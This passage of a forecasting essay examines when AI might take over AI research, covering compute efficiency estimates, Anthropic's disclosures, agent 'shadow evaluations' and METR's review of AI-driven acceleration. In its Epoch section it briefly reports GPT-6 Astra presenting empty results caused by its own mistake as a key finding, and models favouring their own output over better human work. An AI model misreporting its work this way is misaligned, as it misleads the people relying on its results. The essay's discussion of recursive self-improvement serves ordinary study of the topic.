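With k at 0.168, ten times the effective compute lengthens the horizon about fourfold. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours then takes about 44 times the effective compute, or 24 times if k is as high as Llama 2's and 200 times if it is as low as Llama 3.1's. At 18-fold growth a year, a 44-fold rise takes about 16 months. METR's trend since 2023 gives 440 days, or about 14 months, but this agreement is weak confirmation because the formula comes from METR's own data. A month-long horizon on real work would take a further 280-fold rise if the 33-fold gap that Naam found between METR's test and work inside OpenAI is real and doesn't shrink for other reasons. The thousandfold gap in the example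 lies between these two cases.

### Why estimates of efficiency differ

Other researchers have arrived at figures from less than twofold a year to sixtyfold, mostly because they measured different things.

The lowest estimate comes from image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) equates this to an efficiency gain of about 68 per cent a year, and warns that such estimates can vary tenfold depending on the target accuracy. With a harder target, better algorithms explain almost all of the improvement. An earlier 2024 paper by Ho and other colleagues estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.

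At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. This includes gains from training after pretraining. For each level of ability, the paper finds the model that reached it with the least training compute so far, then fits a line through those models over time. Critics replied that the result depends on a few models, such as the largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. When a more efficient company later matches such a model, the efficiency gain looks very large. Without these models, the critics expect a figure close to the earlier estimates.

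Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency by experiment. They took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipes and texts. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable between models trained on different text. Over the whole period, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these reductions multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

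| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the highest ability | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the most efficient methods | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
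| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The sixfold figure is the closest match for estimating when a leading company will reach a threshold, because it tracks the most capable models. The catch-up rate is more relevant to how soon a second company could repeat the result.

The small saving from recipes also agrees with a pessimistic estimate from 2024. One forecaster put the total gain for the standard kind of network at about fivefold since its invention and thought the improvements were probably running out. Another forecaster pointed to newer models that matched older ones at lower prices. The first answered that a cheaper model need not have taken less compute to train. He estimated that a developer could make a network three times smaller, train it on nine times as much text, and use three times the compute to get about the same ability at a lower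 running cost. He was probably right about prices, but if Patel and Han's result holds for larger models, most of the gains came from the data, and he was looking for them in network design.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Companies keep the training compute of most commercial models secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave a rough upper limit on the training compute of many of its own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Kaplan also published the company's pretraining losses since the first Claude model. He was responding to a proposal by Pachocki that companies stop at agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better.

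Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of abilities in recent years, and that a model's pretraining loss now indicates its ability much better than the size of its training run does. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. They include some that were the most capable in the world when they came out. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

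10²⁶ operations is about 330 times what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. In the spring of 2026 one forecaster guessed that Claude Mythos Preview needed about 10²⁷, roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute. He may still be right, since Anthropic said only that most of this year's Claude models were below 10²⁶. But Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, says that people outside the company generally overestimate its training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports his view that recent gains came largely from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the algorithmic research.

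Kaplan compares the two companies' pretraining losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index (AECI), which shows how much the later stages of training contributed. The losses can't be compared between companies because each company measures loss on different text.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
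| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it, because OpenAI gave o3 much more reinforcement learning. Pretraining improved too, at least in 2026. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for a model the company has not released. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, as in the 2020 scaling law, the drop from 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 is equivalent to about 26 times as much effective compute. The exponent for Anthropic's text may differ, and Anthropic hasn't said how much of the drop came from larger training runs.

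These disclosures are evidence against the simplest explanation for the growth in time horizons, which is that companies trained ever larger models. They also don't account for all the compute used. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (text that models write for training) and reinforcement learning all consume it. A model's training run may therefore use only a small part of the compute needed to develop the model. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures, so other companies may depend more on large runs.

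### If it is only scaling, what is research for?

In 2024 a reader told Nesov that relying on scale seemed to contradict expecting much from AI researchers. If progress depends on scale, AI researchers might do little more than get chips into use a bit faster.

Nathan Helm-Burger, another participant, answered that large savings in the cost of training and running models remained to be found, along with gains in peak ability, and that a minimally competent team of AI researchers could find them by working many hours in parallel. Companies would train the new designs at large scale, get better AI researchers, and repeat the process, perhaps within months. He added that this was not inevitable, because people could intervene at many points. In the formula's terms, people raise C until the first AI researchers appear, and those researchers then raise A.

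A third participant gave two reasons to expect easy savings in compute. The first was that many published papers improve efficiency by a few per cent or a few tens of per cent, and such gains compound. Nineteen gains of 10 per cent would multiply effective compute slightly more than sixfold. This works only if the methods combine, which they often don't. One method may need the network's internal numbers in a particular format, while another saves time by never converting them to that format. The second reason was that a person hears or reads about a billion tokens while growing up, and leading models need orders of magnitude more, so it must be possible to learn from far less data.

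Nesov replied that two kinds of discovery were getting mixed up, those that would make AI researchers possible and those that would make superintelligence possible. His scenario requires none of the first kind and leaves plenty of the second for fast AI researchers to find. He thought the compute of 2024 was already enough for a human-level AI researcher with the right methods, but he didn't know whether those methods were necessary or easy to discover. If no method for superintelligence existed at an affordable scale, AI researchers could still speed up the building of physical infrastructure, which would increase C as well as A.

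This answer removes the contradiction but does not show that the first kind of discovery is unnecessary. The last two years suggest that some were needed, since horizons grew with ideas such as reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks and rewards for partial progress. Nesov's distinction still matters for forecasts, because modest ideas that people find on the way to the first AI researchers shorten the wait by a predictable amount. Another participant in the exchange expected research to be lumpier, with one or two big ideas producing most of the progress. If so, a constant yearly growth in A is a poor guide. Ho and colleagues found that leading models began to improve almost twice as fast from about April 2024, but that was several months before the rise of reasoning models, so that one idea may not explain the change.

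### Learning from less data

Nesov also disputed the argument from human learning. A model that learns from less text does not necessarily need less compute, because training compute depends on both the number of tokens and the compute used on each. If a new method learned as much from a billion tokens as current methods learn from 50 trillion, but used 50,000 times as much compute on each token, it would save no compute and A would not change.

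AlphaZero shows that a method can need less data without needing less compute. It needed no human games, but it had to generate an enormous number of its own. Nesov thought the best ways of learning from less data might work similarly, and that the easiest ones to discover would resemble reading the same text repeatedly, with each pass helping less. He said that training an AI researcher with a data-efficient method might take so much compute that a present-day method would do as well with the same amount, in which case discovering the new method would not make AI take over AI research sooner. The other side agreed that learning from less data might not take less compute, but thought it probably would. Nesov replied that he was ambivalent.

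Learning from less data becomes more valuable if text runs out. By Hoffmann's rule, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for about 32 times as much text, and a developer who can't find it gets less from each extra operation. Nesov considered a developer with 50 trillion tokens of real text and enough compute to process 500 trillion. For the same compute, training on 500 trillion tokens of synthetic text might produce a better model than training on the real text ten times, even if the model learns less from each synthetic token than from a new real one.

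His objection is therefore strongest while data is plentiful, as he believed it was in 2024. Patel and Han found that better text saved more compute than better recipes, which supports the view that the text a model learns from can matter more than how cleverly it learns. Researchers can improve the text without making models learn more like people.

### Whether research and compute can be separated

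The formula treats C and A as independent, but it takes compute to find a better method. A researcher with an idea has to train models to learn whether it works, and researchers compete for the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

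Ten times the research labour with the same chips speeds up progress only 3.5-fold, and twice the experiment compute with the same labour speeds it up 1.4-fold. The exponents are guesses, but in any formula of this kind, growth in A depends partly on spending on chips.

Companies spend heavily on compute that brings in no revenue. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, 27 per cent of it to serve paying customers. The other $6.5 billion went to uses such as training, research and serving free users. This would explain how a company can depend on compute while its individual training runs stay small.

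Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that growth in compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Compute can still matter a great deal to the rate of progress without causing that rate to change.

Many methods also work only at scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind present language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. The Transformer's advantage grows as models get larger, so comparing the two designs only in small models would have underestimated it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* points out that part of a new design's value may be that it spreads the work across many chips at once. That ability is of little use to a researcher with few chips.

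Tom Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If a company discovered the design while its runs were small and then scaled up, an analyst would record a fourfold gain in A, though most of the gain came from the increase in C. This matters most for forecasts in which AI researchers improve software on a fixed stock of chips, because those researchers would not have the extra scale.

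Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the error is small in practice because companies probably measure efficiency over short periods. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, the efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. This correction is far smaller than the one for the mixture of experts. Davidson wants companies to publish both figures, because his argument currently rests on a guess about how they measure efficiency.

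Patel and Han's low estimate may partly reflect the same effect. They trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3 took, so methods that help only in large runs would have shown little benefit. Some researchers conclude that small experiments are a poor guide to large models, and that progress depends on choosing the right idea and testing it at full size. If they are right, each test of a new method needs more compute as models grow.

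Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve with extra compute only up to the most they used on one task during training from newer ones that keep improving beyond it. Giving a model of the second kind more compute to think with can make it more capable on a long task without changing E as the formula defines it. The threshold for long-horizon agency may therefore be lower for a company willing to spend more on running its models.

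The link between compute and methods matters most if compute growth slows. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. In the thousandfold example, suppose the growth rate of physical compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from 3-fold a year to 1.7-fold. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year regardless, the gap closes in about 3 years instead of 2.4. If the growth rate of efficiency halves too, the gap closes in 4.8 years.

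## What a changeover to AI-run research would require

If a company reached the threshold for long-horizon agency, its agents could finish long jobs, but the changeover to AI-run research would come only when AI also decided which jobs to do.

### From assistant to director

Epoch AI devised a six-level scale for how much of a task AI carries out, and Anthropic uses it to grade its own research. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the top three levels, which match three states that forecasters need to distinguish.

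| State | Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists | AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AI leads under supervision | AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Choose the task and supervise |
| AI sets the agenda | AL5, "fully autonomous" | Finds a problem, decides what work it needs, then builds, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing essential |

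Each rating on the scale covers one piece of work, so an AL5 rating doesn't amount to a changeover. An agent that finds a slow data pipeline, fixes it and deploys the fix has acted with full autonomy, but people may still have decided which model the company trains, by what method and with how many chips. At the changeover point, AI makes most of those decisions as well.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones that compare AI with people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. An earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, is an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. A broader one, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI that beats top human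 experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

A company could pass the SAR milestone without reaching the changeover, because people and AI together may do better than either alone, and people might go on setting the agenda. The changeover could also come first, if a company with ordinary staff handed its research to agents that are still worse than a team of the world's best researchers. Forecasts of SAR are therefore only approximate forecasts of the changeover.

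AI may also greatly speed up research while people still direct it. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in May and objected that the report's argument left out this possibility.

### How much research AI leads now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most direct estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude was doing, based on internal work records that include Slack messages. Mint reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, so for about two thirds of it, Claude collaborated under close human direction. It had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

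Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard way to measure AI's share of R&D work and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The percentage also doesn't measure how important the work is. If the 26 per cent is mostly routine engineering, the figure could rise much further before Claude had any influence on what Anthropic studies.

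The iXBT article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the main figures from Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but staff handed only 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April. A person had to steer the rest or contribute to them. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal DeepMind test. The report, which also surveyed twelve senior leaders and specialists, describes people as still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run has gone wrong.

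Anthropic's 26 per cent covers all its research and development, including work that people supervise, while Google's 12 per cent covers only code changes that staff delegated completely. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure Anthropic's lead over Google.

In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That conclusion covers only disclosed systems, and companies use models internally before they release them. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by McCandlish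 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless described "signs of life" in this area, according to Globaia's summary of the findings.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

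OpenAI, by its own description, has not reached the changeover either. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, and such an intern still works under human direction.

### One threshold or two

In 2024 Nesov distinguished two levels of ability that people often lump together as artificial general intelligence. Long-horizon capable AI can do many ordinary jobs from beginning to end. Research-capable AI can also develop stronger AI without help. If reaching the first level automatically means reaching the second, AI takes over AI research as soon as it can do long jobs. If not, the world might have capable digital workers for years before the changeover.

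In Nesov's scenario for the second outcome, developers spend $100 billion and more than a year training the first long-horizon system, using 8 gigawatts of power, and it barely works. Its reasoning is unreliable and wanders, but it eventually notices its systematic mistakes and recovers well enough to do routine work quickly and cheaply. Investors rush in and developers scale up again, but they still don't get an AI that can do research, because that would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute and the world has run out of spare chips and power. Governments then have several years to see what AI can do and take control of large stocks of chips.

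He expected a gap because models learn ideas that appear often in their training data. That may be enough for any routine job, but a new research idea hardly appears in the data. If models of the current kind can do some research, scaling will make them better at it. If they can't do any, he thought scaling might not help, even after the models had become agents that earn a lot of money.

Others in the discussion found this hard to imagine. A system with the general abilities of 2024's language models, plus the ability to work on long tasks, seemed to them capable of researching and building stronger AI, because models already had most of a researcher's skills and lacked only the persistence to combine them. They also doubted that a shortage of money would hold research back for long. By the estimate they used, investment supplied about 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute, better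 chips 20 per cent and better algorithms 40 per cent, so an end to rising investment would less than double the remaining wait. Nesov replied that gains from algorithms were probably running out too. He accepted that the two thresholds might turn out to coincide, but said nobody yet knew.

Since then, agents have learned to work alone for days, so researchers can test the disagreement by giving one of them a research question.

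### The shadow evaluations

Most tests of AI on research ask an agent to improve a score that a program computes. These tests are inexpensive and objective, but they exclude any question whose answer a program can't grade. Another approach is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them, but conference reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the ones that get in.

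*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third method, the shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask that paper's authors to grade the result as a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the structure of the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and how to control them. The other, led from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from what it has learned to expect.

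For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 received $3,000 in credits for running the model, further credits for experiments on graphics chips, its own computer and full web access. It worked through a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw and could delegate parts of the job to copies of itself. One copy acted as a referee that saw only the finished paper, and the agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers who wrote the original papers helped set the budgets so that they would be enough for each question.

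The time limit was five days, but the researchers added a day after both agents submitted drafts that their own referee rated "weak reject". The researchers intervened in two other ways. They fixed a fault in OpenClaw that kept crashing the sessions, and they asked for a more readable rewrite at the end.

The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
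| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The reviewers complained that the data was badly justified, the conclusions did not follow from the experiments, and the writing was so dense that they struggled to tell what mattered. They found a few minor results interesting, such as the personas project's finding that training a model on only the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in general.

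The personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40 per cent, although both could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what remained. Both papers also broke an explicit nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS before anyone read them.

Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30 per cent that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, but neither agent did.

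Because a poor scaffold could have caused the failures, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for its models. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It tested its ideas on real-world changes in data, while the first agent had mostly used artificial ones. But like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

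Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and had answered the same questions in their own way, and either fact could have made them harsher. The core team also acknowledges that its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These problems seem unlikely to explain scores this low, especially since the agents' own referee never accepted either paper. A more serious limit is that the results describe the models of mid-2026. Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model.

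### Engineering over days

An AI researcher has to build things before it can learn from them, and the agents could do this. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of chip time and diagnosed broken machines. In the TabPFN run, the agent worked out that four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing. It did this work even though the fault in OpenClaw wiped its working context 14 times.

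Results from automatically marked tests are consistent with this. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

Running experiments for a few days on rented machines is easier than working inside a large company's systems, where OpenAI's agents still failed in most of their attempts to launch training runs. AI agents nearly meet the engineering requirement for projects the size of a conference paper, but not yet for training a leading model.

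### Choosing what to try, and when to stop

Research taste is harder to measure than engineering. The best-known attempt comes from Anthropic, which took records of real research sessions, stopped each one just before the researcher took a wrong turn, and asked Claude for the next step. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4.5 chose a better step than the researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* points out that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such decisions, so continued gains would narrow the gap between an assistant and a researcher.

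The result looks stronger than it is because the test included only sessions where the researcher went wrong. If a researcher errs at one decision in ten, the test leaves out the other nine, where Claude might have chosen worse. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, since both models faced the same kind of case. Anthropic cautions that Claude has not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

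The agents in the shadow evaluations began well, with first hypotheses that both sets of authors considered reasonable and close to their own early ideas. They went wrong when they got bad results. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it got some positive results from the first method, ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificial data. It then concluded that no detector could work, which one reviewer called a huge leap, and wrote a paper arguing this.

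Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so discarding ideas on weak evidence left them with the dullest. But they also failed to abandon approaches that weren't working. After ten rounds of unfavourable reviews, the TabPFN agent added caveats rather than starting again, though it had time and money to spare and could have given the question to a fresh copy of itself with no memory of the failed work. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish local backtracking, such as rerunning a faulty experiment, from backtracking at the level of the project. The agents did the first constantly but never did the second after committing to an approach.

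The test's design explains some of this. The agents had to produce a paper and could not answer that they had found nothing, which pushed them towards a negative result. The researchers disagree about whether the underlying problem is poor creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on an early belief. This matters for forecasts because each problem needs a different remedy. Longer training tasks that reward starting again could plausibly teach an agent to drop a bad approach, but nobody knows how to write a reward for a good new idea.

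### Judging results that no program can mark

Agents do far better when they have a score to improve. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers measure success by how much of the performance lost to weak supervision a method recovers. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked for 800 cumulative hours and came close to solving the problem entirely, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. But people had set the problem, and the agents could see from the score after every attempt whether they were getting closer.

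No such score exists for most research questions, so an agent needs another way to judge its work. The AI referees in the shadow evaluations noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers. For example, one AI referee and the human expert both objected to hand-picked traits in the personas paper. But the AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many small ones, and the agents treated them all alike. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

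If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward to train agents on open-ended questions, as they now do on mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that their data can't show whether AI reviewers have this ability. Both papers under review deserved rejection, so a referee that rejects everything would have looked equally reliable.

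Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, some of which needs judgement of this kind. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to their colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the items on the grading list on average. Epoch would hand over a task only at 100 per cent, which no result reached.

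The models were good at coding and analysing data but weaker at inferring a style from examples and exercising judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It reported the empty results as a key finding about those models. A program checking that the code ran and the numbers added up would not have caught the error.

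Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two have similar ECI scores. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of measures in which AI rates AI, including Anthropic's 26 per cent.

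An average of 82 per cent is further from the goal than it sounds. A model that met each of a task's ten independent items 82 per cent of the time would meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. Real items are not independent, but a few persistent weaknesses can still keep every task below the standard, and a model that overcomes them could take over many tasks at once. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

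METR's findings at Anthropic have the same limit. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the models were improving quickly on well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade, but that METR warned the gains might not extend to messier work.

### New findings and compute

Nesov thought research-capable AI could be expensive to maintain as well as to build, because research continues while a model's parameters stay fixed. A model that had not trained on the latest advances might be unable to add to them. If further training on new papers did not help enough, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch whenever the field moved on. He thought larger models might avoid this problem because they seem better at understanding unfamiliar ideas explained in the prompt.

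The shadow evaluations give mixed evidence on whether reading is enough. The original authors praised the agents' literature reviews, but the agents' finished papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work. The personas agent cited 16 sources, compared with 52 in the original paper, and the TabPFN agent cited 36, compared with 69. Models may find it harder to learn from their own results than from other people's. In another Epoch test, leading models kept notes on their mistakes in a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts. Keeping notes is a simpler alternative to continual learning, but this result suggests that models don't always know what is worth writing down.

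AI agents that do research also need chips for experiments. A lack of compute did not hold back the agents that ran on Opus 4.8, which finished with money unspent. A shortage would matter far more inside a company like Anthropic, where about 30,000 Claude agents were doing research and engineering at any moment in August on its most-used internal platform alone, according to Mint. Even a company with 300,000 chips for experiments could give each of 30,000 agents only ten. The agents also run on chips, so every extra agent leaves fewer for experiments. A DeepMind manager quoted by iXBT described a team that asked for an allowance of Argon's time instead of raw chips.

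When compute is this scarce, whoever allocates it largely sets the research agenda. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by AI companies or chip makers of how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs. Anthropic has published a related figure for one week in July, when 12 per cent of its compute for AI-driven research went to safety work, compared with 6 per cent for its AI research as a whole. Regular figures for the total compute that AI agents control would show a changeover approaching more clearly than the share of code they write, because a company gives up little control by letting a model write code that people then check.

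An agent that divided up compute the way the shadow agents managed their budgets would waste much of it by stopping early and by spending too fast. Taste in choosing experiments is therefore more valuable when chips are scarce. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, only compute limits the pace. That could be true only once agents were good at choosing experiments.

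### How wide the gap is

The evidence from 2026 favours Nesov's claim that the two thresholds are distinct. Agents that could work alone for six days and do all the engineering still failed to answer a research question, so persistence was probably not the main thing missing.

It does not support his estimate of the distance between them. If a 2024 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 8 gigawatts would supply about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. That is roughly 700 times the 10²⁶ that Anthropic gives as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. Agents that work for days therefore arrived with far less compute than his scenario assumed, and the chips and power it had already used are still available for further progress. If research ability needs 1,000 times more effective compute, the gap is the same as in the last section's example, and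 sixfold yearly gains in efficiency would close it in under four years even with no growth in physical compute. A 100-fold gap would take 2.6 years. The gap would last indefinitely only if efficiency stalled as well, and efficiency has kept improving since 2024.

Present agents may also not have reached Nesov's first threshold, the ability to do many ordinary jobs. The models Epoch tested fell short on graphic design as well as on research. In both Epoch's tests and the shadow evaluations, models did well on work that somebody could specify and check, and badly on work that needed judgement, whether or not it was research. Ordinary jobs include plenty of work that needs judgement, so a training method that taught it could get models past both thresholds at about the same time. Nesov's critics expected something close to this, though for a different reason.

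## How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI can speed up research before it directs any, so models may already be improving faster even though AI has not taken over AI research. Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models and that this has sped up its work. Until November 2026, though, outsiders could check such claims only against released models.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

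Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They submitted a report of about 100 pages, Anthropic removed what it did not want public, and METR published the rest on 5 November. Long extracts appear in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, compute use by type of training, headcount, code counts, spending on agents and staff survey results. They also interviewed about 15 people. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

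Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement inside the team.

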